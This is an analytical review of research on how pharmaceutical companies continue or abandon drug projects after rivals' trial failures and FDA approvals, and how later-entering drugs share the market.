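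Krieger checked whether terminations were already rising before the news of a rival's failure, since the news then couldn't be the whole explanation. He found no significant change in the three quarters before each failure. To check that companies weren't simply reacting to their own results, he also limited the analysis to projects in their first six quarters of Phase II, and his estimates barely changed. Few of these companies could have had final results of their own, because the median Phase II trial in his data takes ten quarters.

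Finally, the reacting firms must not have caused the news. The FDA decisions that Rao and Kao use largely meet this condition. However, they are less surprising than trial results, because competitors have often seen the rival's Phase III data months earlier. Some will have decided whether to continue their own projects before the approval, so a study that measures reactions only from the approval date will tend to underestimate them.

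## Drug projects after a competitor's trial fails

A rival's failure helps to separate the discouragement effect from the learning effect because it reverses both. With one fewer competitor, a firm can expect a larger market, which is a reason to continue. But if the competitor used the same technology, its failure also suggests that the firm's own drug may fail, which is a reason to stop. If firms stop more often after a close rival fails, the bad news about their own drug must have mattered more to them than the larger market.

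The continuation rule gives the growth in the prize needed to keep a firm in the race after a rival fails. The firm in the earlier example was 40% sure of its approach and had an even chance of success if the approach was sound. Success would bring a prize of 60, and the firm still had to spend 10, both in tens of millions of dollars. Suppose a rival with the same approach and the same odds fails. The firm's confidence drops only to 25%, because even a sound approach produces a failed drug half the time. Its expected prize is now one-eighth of the new prize, so it should stop unless the prize has grown from 60 to more than 80. If the rival had used an unrelated technology, the firm would still be 40% confident, and any growth in the prize would give it more reason to continue.

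### The option to stop halfway

In Krieger's decision tree, a firm pays part of a trial's cost to start, either learns that a rival has failed or hears nothing, and then chooses whether to pay the rest or stop. If a rival using the same technology for the same disease fails, the firm's own chance of success is lower and its prize is larger. If the firm hears nothing, its chance of success looks somewhat better and its prize somewhat smaller, because the rival is probably still on its way to the market.

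A firm has more reason to enter a race against a rival using the same technology if it can stop partway. In the earlier example, the firm that was only 30% confident in the approach stayed out because it expected to earn $90 million and would have had to spend $100 million. Suppose it can instead spend $20 million now and decide whether to spend the other $80 million after seeing the rival's result. The rival has a 15% chance of succeeding, which would show the firm that the approach works. Even if the firm's prize has then shrunk to $450 million, it can expect $225 million from spending the remaining $80 million. If the rival fails, the firm's confidence drops to about 18%. Even with a prize of $750 million it would expect only $66 million, so it stops. On average the firm gains about $2 million this way, compared with a loss of $10 million if it had committed the full $100 million at the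 start.

The tree also implies that some firms should react more than others to a rival's failure. A firm judges a technology from public evidence and from private evidence in its own trials. It relies more on its own trials as their data accumulate, so it should react less when its project is late in development. The number of competitors matters too, since going from two competitors to one raises the prize much more than going from eleven to ten.

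### How Phase II projects responded

Krieger tested these predictions on his 10,639 Phase II projects from 1997 to 2014. For each quarter of a project, he recorded whether a rival had failed in the previous two quarters. He then used a Cox proportional hazards model, in which a project's hazard rate of termination is a baseline multiplied by a factor for recent news. The baseline varies by disease and with the time a project has spent in Phase II.

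The model's coefficients are logarithms of these factors, so a coefficient of 0.739 multiplies the hazard rate by e^0.739, or about 2.09, a rise of 109%.

| Failed rival | Projects that ever had one | Coefficient | Change in the hazard rate of termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | 11% | 0.739 | +109% |
| Different disease, same technology | 43% | 0.158 | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | 95% | −0.048 | −5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

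When a rival's project for the same disease and using the same technology fails, the learning effect clearly outweighs the effect of reduced competition, and firms become more likely to abandon their own projects. The estimate is imprecise because few projects had such a rival fail, but a plausible range for the increase in the abandonment rate is about 70% to 155%. Krieger found no effect when he combined all rivals' failures, because most involved a different technology and those had no effect on average.

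Firms usually terminate 1.2% of projects each quarter. A close rival's failure would raise that rate to about 2.5%, but only for the first six months after the news. Over those six months, roughly five projects in a hundred would end instead of two or three.

Firms react more strongly when the failed rival was also competing for their patients, even though they gain part of the market in that case. Krieger argues that this is because failures in the same disease are better evidence about a firm's own project. Doctors may accept a serious side effect in a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept in a drug for children, so a failure in one disease doesn't rule out another use. He also allows that firms may simply pay more attention to close rivals. When he looked only at projects in their first few years of Phase II, the 17% rise after failures in other diseases lost statistical significance,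 while the 109% rise remained significant.

A larger potential market does keep firms from dropping projects when there isn't much competition. Among projects with fewer than the median number of competitors, firms were significantly less likely to stop after a rival using a different technology failed in the same disease. Krieger found the same result when he measured competition by the number of approved drugs for the disease instead of drugs in development. He found no clear effect in diseases with many competitors.

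He also looked at 3,195 Phase III projects that had a rival fail in Phase II. None of the three kinds of failure detectably changed the projects' termination rate, which fits the prediction that firms with more data of their own pay less attention to others. This isn't a very hard test, though, because a rival's failure in Phase III would be a much stronger warning to a firm with a project in Phase III.

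Firms stopped projects in response to a rival's failure whether they were ahead of the rival or behind it. Krieger compared firms that had entered Phase II well before the failed rival, at about the same time, and well after it. All three groups responded similarly, though the response was largest among firms that had entered well before.

Projects with more than five same-technology rivals had a 24% higher termination rate throughout Phase II. Krieger interprets this as evidence that firms start riskier projects when they expect to learn from others, as the tree predicts. It could also mean that popular targets are harder than they look. Firms with this many rivals reacted less to a same-technology failure in another disease, perhaps because they expected more results soon.

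Krieger simulated what would have happened if firms had ignored same-technology failures. Firms would have terminated 129 fewer projects, or about 5%, and kept projects going for another 1,683 project-quarters in total. At $13 million for a ten-quarter Phase II trial, firms redirected or saved about $2.2 billion. That is only about $120 million a year over eighteen years, although $13 million is at the low end of published estimates of a trial's cost. The simulation assumes that firms would have started the same projects anyway, and it can't show whether stopping was the right decision.

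### Two slips, and what the study leaves out

When Krieger pools all same-technology failures, he gets a coefficient of 0.274 and calls it a 23% increase, but it implies an increase of about 32% (e^0.274 ≈ 1.32). This error doesn't affect the numbers in the table above.

The other slip concerns Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug solanezumab, which failed in a large trial in 2016. Krieger describes it as a BACE inhibitor, a drug that blocks an enzyme the body uses to make amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Solanezumab is an antibody that binds to amyloid. The mistake doesn't affect his estimates, but it shows how hard it is to say which projects share a technology. By his definition, the two kinds of drug use different technologies, but both depend on the idea that amyloid drives the disease, so when one fails, developers of the other have reason to worry. Some of the failures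 in the table's last row probably worried other developers in this way, which would hide part of the encouragement that firms get from a less crowded market.

A more important limit is that the study doesn't measure how firms respond to a rival's success. Krieger counts a failure only if no drug with the same target and action had yet reached the market for that disease, so his results describe responses to bad news about unproven approaches.

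A study of failures can't show whether a rival's success encourages or discourages firms using the same technology, because both effects are larger after a success and the study can't show which grows more. A Phase II project has about a 16% chance of reaching approval, so its failure removes only that chance of a future competitor, while an approval makes the competitor certain. The remaining prize should therefore shrink far more after an approval than it grows after a failure. The firm's confidence also changes more after a success. In the example at the start of this section, it fell from 40% to 25% when the rival failed, but it would have risen to 100% if the rival had succeeded.

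### Why some firms quit and others carried on

The best-documented case of firms stopping after a rival's failure involves IDO inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. After Incyte's epacadostat failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended trials of their own IDO inhibitors. NewLink's drug acted on the same enzyme as Incyte's and was being tested in a cancer that Incyte was also pursuing, so it was the closest kind of rival in Krieger's classification. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended its trials even though it had acquired its drug in a $1.25 billion deal.

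Firms were more divided after a heart disease drug failed. On 2 December 2006, Pfizer found that torcetrapib, then in Phase III, increased patients' risk of death and heart problems. The drug blocked a protein called CETP, which moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. According to Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, Pfizer had spent $800 million on it and expected sales of around $20 billion a year. AstraZeneca ended its own CETP project, but Roche and Merck continued theirs. Merck slowed down and studied the basic biology of CETP. Unlike torcetrapib, its drug did not appear to raise blood pressure.

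Roche and Merck had reasons to continue that IDO developers mostly lacked. Torcetrapib had harmed patients, and Merck could use blood pressure to investigate whether the harm came from inhibiting the target or only from Pfizer's molecule. Epacadostat hadn't helped patients enough, and there was little reason to expect another drug with the same target to do better. The market for CETP drugs was also enormous, and Pfizer, the leader, had just left it.

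In Krieger's kind of data, Merck would look like a company that hadn't reacted, because it slowed down but never stopped.

Garzón-Vico and colleagues also found that, in general, biotech projects were more likely to fail when other firms had more failures with related drugs, and less likely to fail when other firms had more successes. The result on successes is interesting because so few studies include them, but it's weak evidence that firms change their minds. Fields where the science works produce more successes, and projects in those fields would fail less often even if firms ignored each other.

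### What happened when firms had to publish their results

How much a firm can learn from a rival's failure depends on what the rival reveals. US rule changes in 2007 and 2017 made companies reveal more.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to publish details of many trials, including their results. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, followed 6,537 company projects from 2002 to 2012. They counted a project as suspended if the company announced it or if there had been no news for an unusually long time. The chance that a company suspended a project in a given year was 4.7 percentage points higher after the law, adjusting for differences between firms, diseases and projects. This is a large increase compared with the average of 11% a year over the whole period.

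Comparing the years before and after 2007 could pick up other changes, such as the financial crisis, so Hsu and colleagues also compared diseases. Academic researchers had been registering their trials since medical journals began to require it a few years earlier, so the law should have added less information in diseases where universities ran many of the trials. Suspensions did rise more in diseases where companies ran most of the trials, but only by about half a percentage point for a typical difference in the companies' share. The law may therefore explain only part of the 4.7-point rise.

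Before the law, a firm was less likely to suspend a project if more competitors in the same disease and phase had suspended theirs in the previous year. After the law, it was more likely to. Hsu and colleagues argue that firms previously knew only that a rival had dropped out, which improved their own sales prospects, and that afterwards they could also see why. The change was concentrated among firms that had advanced few projects in recent years. Hsu and colleagues found no overall response to rivals' advances to the next phase, before or after the law.

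These results are compatible with Krieger's because the two studies define rivals differently. Hsu and colleagues group projects by disease and phase without separating technologies. Krieger also doesn't estimate his effects separately for the years before and after 2007, so much of the 109% rise may come from the later years.

A problem with this explanation is that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2007 law didn't require companies to report results for drugs that never won approval, which are the failures rivals would have learned from. They also note that only 39.5% of the trials covered by the law had results reported within a year. Hsu and colleagues, however, find that reporting of detailed results rose sharply, to roughly 70%. Firms evidently could see more results than before, but it's less clear that they could see more about the failures.

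The 2017 rule closed this gap by requiring results whether or not the drug was approved. Cunningham and colleagues find that the share of unsuccessful Phase II trials with results out within two years rose from 60% to 75%, while the share for successful trials rose from 85% to 92%. Companies also slowed down:

- The median Phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700.
- Less than half of Phase I trials had a follow-up trial within a year, down from nearly 70%.
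- Phase II cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, where earlier trials had about eight.

Cunningham and colleagues think the companies were waiting for one another. In their model, two firms can each run a trial now or later. If the two drugs are likely to succeed or fail together, each firm would rather see the other's result first, and waiting becomes more attractive as that result becomes more likely to be made public. A firm may also wait for the purely commercial reason of seeing whether its rival has already taken the market. Slower trials alone therefore don't show that firms are learning about the science.

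Waiting also conflicts with Krieger's assumption that drug developers would lose too much by holding back. That assumption may have been reasonable in 2014, when his data end. If firms now delay to see others' results, more of them will learn of a rival's failure before committing money, and fewer will have a project to terminate.

The evidence that companies wait for others' results goes beyond a before-and-after comparison. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also reported more results after 2017, but their trials slowed much less than companies' trials did, so the paperwork of reporting probably doesn't explain the slowdown. After 2017, companies also finished cancer drug trials more slowly when many trials of related drugs had ended but not yet reported. A doubling in the number of these pending results was associated with a drop of about a fifth in the chance that a company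 would complete its trial in a given month. There was no such pattern before 2017.

The slowdown may have other causes. Trials may have become more expensive or complicated around the same time, and the slowdown began a little before the rule took effect. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the early start to companies anticipating the rule, which regulators had announced in 2014. They also excluded data from after March 2020 to check that the pandemic wasn't responsible.

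The same paper also examines how rivals' successes and failures affect whether firms start trials, though not whether they stop them. A company was more likely to start a Phase II trial when other firms had more successful Phase II trials of drugs with the same mechanism, and less likely when they had more unsuccessful ones. For competing drugs in the same therapeutic class, rivals' successes discouraged new trials and their failures encouraged them, although the first effect was only marginally significant. Cunningham and colleagues find that these patterns are clearest for Phase II results. The estimates for rivals' Phase III results are weaker and tend to have the opposite sign, perhaps because a rival that succeeds in Phase III is close to taking the market and there is little left to learn about whether the approach works.

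## Drug projects after a competitor's drug is approved

Competitors usually learn little about the science from an approval that they hadn't already learned from the rival's trial results, but the approval lets doctors prescribe the rival's drug to patients the competitors had hoped to treat. If a rival's success ever leads companies to abandon their projects, it should do so after an approval.

In the most direct test, Rao followed the fifteen largest drug companies in 294 diseases, treating each disease as a market, to see whether they started, continued or quit Phase III after the FDA ruled on a competitor's drug. Most of these markets weren't crowded. In 52% of them, only one drug from these companies ever reached Phase III, and only 30 markets had two or more approved drugs from these companies by the end of 2008.

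Competitors could also be fairly confident that the FDA would approve a drug under review, but they couldn't tell when. In an average year the agency approved 26% of the drugs it was reviewing, rejected 2% and kept reviewing the rest, so more than nine in ten final decisions were approvals.

### One approval, then several

Rao estimated how a company's odds of staying in Phase III rather than quitting, and its odds of starting Phase III, changed with the number of competitors that had an approved drug for the disease. She compared each market with itself in other years and adjusted for differences between companies. A negative number in the table means companies were less likely to continue or start when more competitors had an approved drug. The number in brackets is the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat an estimate as distinguishable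 from zero if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2.

| Approved competitors | Continuing Phase III, 15 largest companies | Continuing Phase III, all companies | Starting Phase III, 15 largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 (−0.49) | 0.15 (0.33) | −2.27 (−7.48) |
| 2 | −1.41 (−1.59) | −0.51 (−0.79) | −2.97 (−6.64) |
| 3 | −2.15 (−1.99) | −0.69 (−0.84) | −2.57 (−3.88) |
| 4 | −4.80 (−2.73) | −1.75 (−1.57) | −4.06 (−3.96) |

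One approved competitor had no detectable effect on large companies already in Phase III, but three or four made them more likely to quit. A company in Phase III had about a 5% chance of quitting in an average year. If Rao's estimates are changes in log-odds, as in the logit models elsewhere in the paper, one approved competitor would raise that chance to about 7%, two to 19% and three to 33%.

The first of those figures, the yearly chance of quitting after one approval, could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Krieger found that a close rival's failure doubled the rate at which companies gave up, and Rao could easily have missed an effect of that size. She reports that a competitor's approval makes a company less likely to continue, but her estimates don't establish this for a single approval.

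Only ten of the 294 markets had three or more approved drugs from these companies, so the estimates for that many approvals rest on little data. The estimate for five approved competitors is large and positive but has a t-statistic of zero, so it is useless. When Rao added smaller companies, expanding the sample to 513 markets, the effect on continuing Phase III became much weaker and was statistically significant only with six approved competitors. She writes that the patterns hold for all companies, which is true for starting Phase III but overstates the evidence for continuing it.

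Companies reacted more clearly when the FDA rejected a competitor's drug. They became much more likely to continue their own projects (3.73, with a t-statistic of 2.87), as one would expect if they care about competition. But her yearly rates imply that the data include only about thirteen rejections, compared with roughly 170 approvals.

Companies' explanations also suggest that competition ends a minority of late-stage projects. Rao cites figures from Recap, a firm that tracks biotech companies, on 66 drugs abandoned in Phase III. For about eight of them (12%), the developer gave the reason as "pipeline prioritization", a label that covers small and crowded markets. Such labels are only a rough guide to the real reason.

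### Why a project near its end is different

A single approval strongly discouraged other companies from starting Phase III. On average, a company in Rao's data that hadn't yet started had about a 15% chance of doing so in a given year, and her estimate implies that one approved competitor would cut this to about 2%.

The remaining cost explains much of the difference. Suppose two companies each have a drug with an even chance of succeeding in a Phase III trial that costs $100 million. Each would earn $300 million from a success if it had the market to itself, so its expected prize is $150 million. A rival's approval then cuts the prize to $180 million and the expected prize to $90 million. A company that hasn't started the trial would have to spend $100 million for an expected $90 million, so it stays out. A company that has already spent $60 million needs only another $40 million, so it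 continues. If two more rivals win approval and the prize falls to $60 million, the expected prize is $30 million, less than the $40 million left to spend, so the second company quits too. The table's first and last columns show this pattern.

A second advantage for a company in mid-trial is that it can usually finish the trial as designed, whereas a company that starts after the approval may have to test its drug against the rival's.

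It's also possible that companies in Phase III react before a rival's drug is approved, when the rival publishes its results or applies for approval. Rao's estimates offer little support for this. A competitor's pending application discouraged companies from starting Phase III (−1.03, t = −4.22) but had no clear effect on whether they continued it (−0.52, t = −1.03). Some companies may have quit even earlier, when the rival reported its trial results, but Rao doesn't have the dates of those results.

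Within Phase III, companies should also be more likely to continue the further along they are, since a company in its fourth year has less left to spend than one in its first. Rao's results on this are inconsistent. In the estimates behind the table, companies were most likely to continue in the first year, but in her later estimates, which sort markets into two types, they were least likely to continue in the first two years.

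### Reasons to discount the effect on starting

The drop from 15% to 2% is probably an overestimate, because Rao found that companies were less likely to start Phase III after almost anything a rival did.

| What one competitor had done | Effect on starting Phase III |
|---|---|
| Was still in Phase III | −1.18 |
| Had quit Phase III | −1.35 |
| Had won approval | −2.27 |
| Had been rejected by the FDA | −3.31 |

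A rejection leaves more of the market for other companies, so if they cared only about competition, it should have encouraged them to start projects. Rao was surprised that exits discouraged them, and suggests that companies may have learned from exits that some diseases are hard to research. They could have learned the same from rejections.

Part of the pattern may come from the arithmetic of Rao's method. She compares each market with itself, which in effect measures each company's start against the average for its market. If one company started earlier than that average, the others as a group must have started later, so the first company's move will appear to have held them back. The same arithmetic could explain why companies in Phase III seemed far more likely to continue after a competitor quit. The sign of that result reversed when Rao dropped the comparison within markets and used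 a smaller set of 125 diseases.

Comparing a competitor that has an approved drug with one still in Phase III gives a fairer measure of approval's effect, because the arithmetic affects both. The gap is 1.09 in log odds, so the odds of starting a project are about two-thirds lower after approval than during Phase III, which is still a large effect.

The entry figures also seem to measure delay more than permanent deterrence. Fifteen companies in 294 markets over fourteen years would have more than 60,000 yearly chances to start Phase III, but Rao's data include only about 3,900, evidently because she included only companies that eventually started. A company that permanently dropped its plans after a rival's approval wouldn't appear in the data, so the study could understate discouragement in this respect.

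### What a rival's approval costs, according to the model

The regressions compare outcomes but don't put a value on the competition, so Rao also built a model of the decision. In the model a company in Phase III chooses each year whether to continue, apply for approval or quit. Continuing has a cost that depends on how long the company has been in the phase. Each company also gets private news about its own drug, such as an unexpected side effect. An application leads to approval with the same yearly probability for everyone, and an approved drug then earns a yearly profit of

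π + δ × (number of approved competitors)

Here π is the profit with no competition and δ (delta) is the change caused by each approved competitor.

Rao can't observe these profits for most drugs because most never reach the market, so she infers them from companies' decisions. If companies rarely quit in a certain situation, continuing must be worth a lot to them, and if they quit more often when competitors have approved drugs, δ must be negative. Disease prevalence and drug sales predicted these decisions poorly, so she sorted the markets statistically into two unlabeled types.

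She set π to 1 and estimated δ at −1.26 in about three-quarters of the markets, including those for cystic fibrosis and myeloid leukemia, and at −0.80 in the rest. Taken literally, these estimates mean that one approved competitor turns a company's profit into a loss in the first group of markets and removes 80% of it in the second. They can't be accurate descriptions of sales, because at least two of these companies launched drugs in 30 of the markets.

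The estimate, δ, probably reflects more than lost sales. The model assumes that a rival's approval doesn't change a company's opinion of its own drug or the cost of its trials. If approvals make trials more expensive, δ will include that expense and look too negative. If approvals are encouraging news about the science, δ will understate the damage from competition. The direct evidence for δ is also weak. When Rao simply predicted companies' choices within each type of market, an extra approved competitor made them only slightly less likely to continue, and neither estimate was statistically significant. In the smaller group of markets, approved competitors were associated with more companies starting Phase III.

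She acknowledges that the model also simplifies by treating all fifteen companies as equally capable and each market as separate, although a competitor's launch in one disease might lead a company to invest more in another.

Rao used the model to estimate the effect of faster FDA decisions, which let a company sell for longer but also bring competitors to market sooner. The value of applying rose by 19% when rivals were far behind, but fell by 25% when one rival had already applied, because the company would have had less time alone on the market. In her 2015 draft, she concluded that speed helps companies only when competitors are far from launching. In the published version, *Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2020), she emphasizes instead that faster decisions and longer exclusivity could draw more companies into Phase III even though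 they intensify competition. In both versions, the prospect of competition reduces what a company can expect to gain, but not always by enough to keep it out.

### Starting human trials when others are ahead

Companies can respond to rivals before Phase III by deciding whether to move a drug from preclinical work into human trials. In *Rival Signals and Project Selection*, Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos studied how this decision depended on the number of rival projects for the same disease at fifteen large companies from 1999 to 2016.

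Companies were 18.3 percentage points less likely to start human trials when the number of rival preclinical projects was one standard deviation higher. They were 11.1 points more likely to start them when the number of rival projects already in human trials was one standard deviation higher. A company expects a crowded market when many rivals have preclinical projects, but it may take rivals' human trials as a sign that a drug for the disease is worth attempting.

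The appendix to *Rival Signals and Project Selection* breaks this down by the stage rivals had reached. The table shows the percentage-point change associated with one more rival project. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Stage of the rival project | Company starts Phase I | Company moves on to Phase II | Company's drug reaches the market |
|---|---|---|---|
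| Preclinical | −0.4* | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Phase I | +0.5* | −1.1* | −0.5 |
| Phase II | +0.8* | +1.0* | −0.6* |
| Phase III | +0.9* | +0.4 | +1.0* |
| Regulatory stage | +0.3 | +3.4 | +5.2* |

Markou and colleagues conclude that rivals at the same stage or earlier discourage a company, while rivals further along attract it. Their data on starting Phase I support this well, but the evidence is weaker for moving into Phase II, where only two of the five estimates are significant.

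The last column shows how projects fared when companies followed their rivals. Companies were more likely to start human trials when many rivals were in Phase II, but those projects were slightly less likely to reach the market. Projects were more likely to succeed when the rivals were in Phase III or at the regulatory stage. Starting Phase II shows only that a rival believes in its drug, but by the start of Phase III the rival has usually seen the drug work in patients. In its account of the study, Cambridge Judge Business School advises companies to give rivals' moves no weight until the rivals have completed Phase II successfully. A rival's success in a different disease within the same broad medical area didn't change a company's chances.

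Some of this could happen without companies learning from one another. In a disease with well-understood biology, more rivals will have reached Phase III and a new project will also be more likely to work. The study checks whether companies respond to information by separating biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, from conventional chemical drugs. Companies with a biologic responded to rivals' clinical trials of biologics but hardly at all to trials of chemical drugs. Rivals' preclinical projects discouraged companies whether the rival drug was a biologic or a chemical drug. This is roughly what one would expect if companies learn about the technology from rivals' clinical projects but see preclinical ones mainly as future competition. Preclinical rivals also discouraged companies far more in rare diseases, where a few competitors can take most of the patients.

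### Whether the two studies conflict

Rao finds that companies are less likely to enter after a rival succeeds, while Markou and colleagues find that they are more likely to enter when rivals are advanced. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the companies decide at different times, when their rivals have made different amounts of progress.

A company choosing whether to start Phase I knows little about its own drug, so evidence from a rival can change its decision, and Phase I costs little compared with Phase III. A company choosing whether to start Phase III already has its own data from patients, so it learns less from the rival, and it must commit a large sum to a market that the rival may already control. A rival still in trials has provided some information but hasn't taken any patients and may yet fail, while an approved rival already has patients. This fits the difference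 that Cunningham and colleagues found between rivals' Phase II and Phase III results.

Rao finds that competitors in Phase III discourage a company that is about to enter the same phase, but Markou and colleagues' rule implies that these competitors should attract it because they are one step ahead. Markou and colleagues didn't test entry into Phase III, so it isn't certain that the rule fails there. However, when Rao compared different diseases rather than changes within each disease over time, companies were more likely to start Phase III where competitors were already in that phase or had one approved drug. Good markets attract many companies, which may explain part of what Markou and colleagues found, but not all of it, because clinical-stage rivals still encouraged companies after their analysis adjusted for fixed differences between diseases.

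Neither study separates technologies as finely as Krieger does. Rao groups all drugs for a disease together, so an approved competitor might use the same mechanism as the company's drug or a different one. In her averages, a strong discouraging effect from successes with other technologies could offset an encouraging effect from successes with the same technology.

### Second drugs that started before the first approval

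The development dates of later drugs in a class (a group of drugs that work in the same way) don't fit the critics' label "me-too," which implies that companies waited for a rival to succeed and then copied the idea. Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development collected these dates for 40 classes in which the first drug won US approval between 1998 and 2011. The classes produced 108 approvals, according to Applied Clinical Trials. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) reports the full results.

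The median time between the first and the second approval in a class fell from 4.7 years for classes that began in 1998–2004 to 2.3 years for those that began in 2005–2011. By the time the first drug won approval, most of the later ones were well into development. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, gives the share of later drugs that had reached each stage:

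| Stage that later drugs had reached when the first won approval | Classes that began in 1998–2011 | Classes that began in 2005–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 66% | 90% |
| Phase II | 60% | 83% |
| Phase III | 42% | 57% |

Pharmafile reports that all the later drugs had a patent application somewhere in the world before the first drug was approved, and 96% had one in the United States. In several classes, the first drug approved had entered development later than some of the drugs it beat. So companies can overtake one another, and the conditions for epsilon-preemption, in which any follower quits at once, don't hold in these classes.

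The second drug to reach the market has usually lost a race by a few years. Its developer committed to the science before anyone had shown that it would lead to an approved product. By the time the first drug was approved, the company had often paid for most of its own trials, and a second drug can still earn a good deal, so continuing was an easy decision. More than half of the later drugs also received priority review, so the FDA expected many of them to be more than copies of the first.

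The Tufts figures make companies look more persistent than they were, because the sample includes only drug classes with at least two approved drugs, and only the approved drugs within those classes. Projects that companies dropped after a rival's approval are missing. The figures therefore can't show how often an approval ends other projects, and Rao's estimates on quitting are better evidence about that.

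The Tufts comparison is also limited because the researchers counted approvals only up to about 2014. A second drug in a class that began in 2011 was counted only if it was approved within roughly three years, while one in a class that began in 1998 had around sixteen. Slow second drugs are therefore missing from the recent classes, which shortens the measured gap. Their absence also raises the share of later drugs that were already in trials at the first approval, since a company that began work after that approval would need most of a decade to finish. Competition may well have intensified, but the fall in the gap from 4.7 to 2.3 years exaggerates the change, and it isn't clear by how much.

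### Whether companies were racing at all

*Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015) reports that Joseph DiMasi of Tufts describes drug development as a "highly risky competitive race". But companies can work on the same idea at the same time without racing. They may have read the same scientific papers and begun work independently, paying little attention to one another.

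In *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested whether drug companies race each other in research. They had detailed records of what ten companies spent on each early research program. Economists at the time often cited the industry as a prime example of strategic racing, which would mean that one company's spending on a program moved with its rivals'. According to Rao's summary of the paper, different companies' spending was only weakly related once Cockburn and Henderson had allowed for changes in scientific opportunity. Companies responded more to promising science than to their rivals' spending.

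Rao cautions, as Cockburn and Henderson do themselves, that a weak relationship between companies' spending doesn't prove that they ignore one another. Each company's spending may already reflect what it expects the others to do. And if one company's push leads some rivals to speed up and others to give up, these reactions could largely cancel out in the average. Cockburn and Henderson also study spending on discovery, years before anyone has won approval. Companies may pay little attention to rivals at that stage and much more once a competitor's drug is on sale.

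## Market shares of later drugs and the hepatitis C cures

Outsiders can measure a company's potential earnings after a rival's success better than any other part of the continuation rule, because drug sales are on record. Several studies have measured the market shares that the second, third and fourth drugs of a kind usually win.

### What it costs to arrive later

Berndt, Bui and colleagues (1996), in *The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition*, followed monthly US sales from 1977 to 1993 of four ulcer drugs that reduce stomach acid in the same way. After adjusting for price, marketing, quality and time on the market, they found that each later drug sold about 40% less than the one before it. The table shows each drug's actual share in May 1993 and the share it would have had, given this 40% drop, if the drugs had differed only in their order of entry.

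| Drug and company | US launch | Share if only order mattered | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagamet (SmithKline) | 1977 | 46% | 21% |
| Zantac (Glaxo) | 1983 | 28% | 55% |
| Pepcid (Merck) | 1986 | 17% | 15% |
| Axid (Lilly) | 1988 | 10% | 9% |

The third and fourth drugs won roughly the market shares that their order of entry would predict, but Zantac overtook Tagamet despite launching six years later and initially costing 56% more. Zantac sold better because it had fewer reported interactions with other drugs (one by 1993, against Tagamet's twelve), it won approval for acid reflux five years before Tagamet did, and two companies' sales forces promoted it. Part of the safety advantage may not have been real, since doctors had had longer to discover Tagamet's problems. Patients took Zantac twice a day instead of four times, but Berndt and colleagues found no clear effect of that on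 sales.

Later drugs also needed more visits from sales representatives for every unit they sold, so a late company gets a smaller market share and spends more on sales visits per unit.

Four drugs are too few to show what usually happens. Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, used 50 later drugs that American and French regulators had mostly judged little better than what was already available. They measured each drug's peak share, meaning its highest monthly share of prescriptions in its first four years. For a second drug, their formula is

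peak share = 0.23 + 0.46 × promotion − 0.009 × delay − 0.06 if a third drug follows

Promotion is the drug's share of all promotional spending in its market during the drug's first year. Delay is the number of quarters since the previous launch, capped at fourteen. The average second drug had 53% of the promotion. If it launches two years after the first and a third drug follows, its peak market share is 0.23 + 0.24 − 0.07 − 0.06, or 34%.

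For a third drug, the formula reduces to 0.05 + 0.46 × promotion − 0.002 × delay. With the average promotion of 29% and the same two-year delay, the peak share is 17%. A fourth drug gets about 12%.

Régnier and Ridley report that a third drug's market share is 18 points lower than a second's with equal promotion, but that figure applies only to a drug launched immediately after the previous one in a market where no third drug follows the second. In the example above, a third drug with 53% of the promotion would reach 28%, six points behind the second drug's 34%. Most of the gap between 34% and 17% therefore comes from companies promoting third drugs less. Companies may promote them less because they expect them to sell poorly, in which case extra promotion would help less than the formula predicts. Régnier and Ridley tested for this and found little sign of it, though with only 50 drugs the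 test isn't a strong one.

These shares can be used in the continuation rule. Without a third drug, the second drug in the example would reach a 40% share. A company that had expected to have the market to itself would keep 40% of its prize, so the rival's success would make it more willing to continue only if it had given the shared approach less than a 40% chance of working. If it had expected to come first and win 60% of the market, it would keep two-thirds of its prize, so the threshold would be two-thirds. This calculation assumes that the rival's success proves the approach works and that nothing else changes. It also ignores the cost of promotion, which is considerable for a company doing more than half of the promotion.

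### How much the lead and the quality matter

A long delay after the first drug reduces the second drug's market share more than it reduces the shares of later drugs. Each year of delay lowers the second drug's peak share by almost four points and a third drug's by less than one. According to RAPS, half of the second drugs in classes that began in 1998–2011 arrived within 2.7 years. In Régnier and Ridley's formula, a delay of 2.7 years lowers the second drug's peak share by about ten points. The dissertation *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling* also finds that the disadvantage grows with the time between the first drug and the later one.

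Cha and Yu (2014), in *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, found a smaller penalty for being late in 492 launches across 131 drug classes. They compared each drug's share of sales ten years after the first launch with an equal split among all the drugs in the class. The first drug's share was only six percentage points above an equal split, and the second through fifth drugs did about equally well. A lead of a year or less gave no advantage, but a lead of three years or more gave a substantial one. First drugs from large companies got much more than an equal share, while first drugs from other companies got less.

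Cha and Yu emphasize that the first drug led its class less than half the time, but each class had several later drugs that could beat it. Given the number of drugs in each class, the first would have led about a third of the time if all had been equally likely to lead. For a company deciding whether to continue, the relevant chance is that its own drug will lead, which is lower than the chance that some later drug will.

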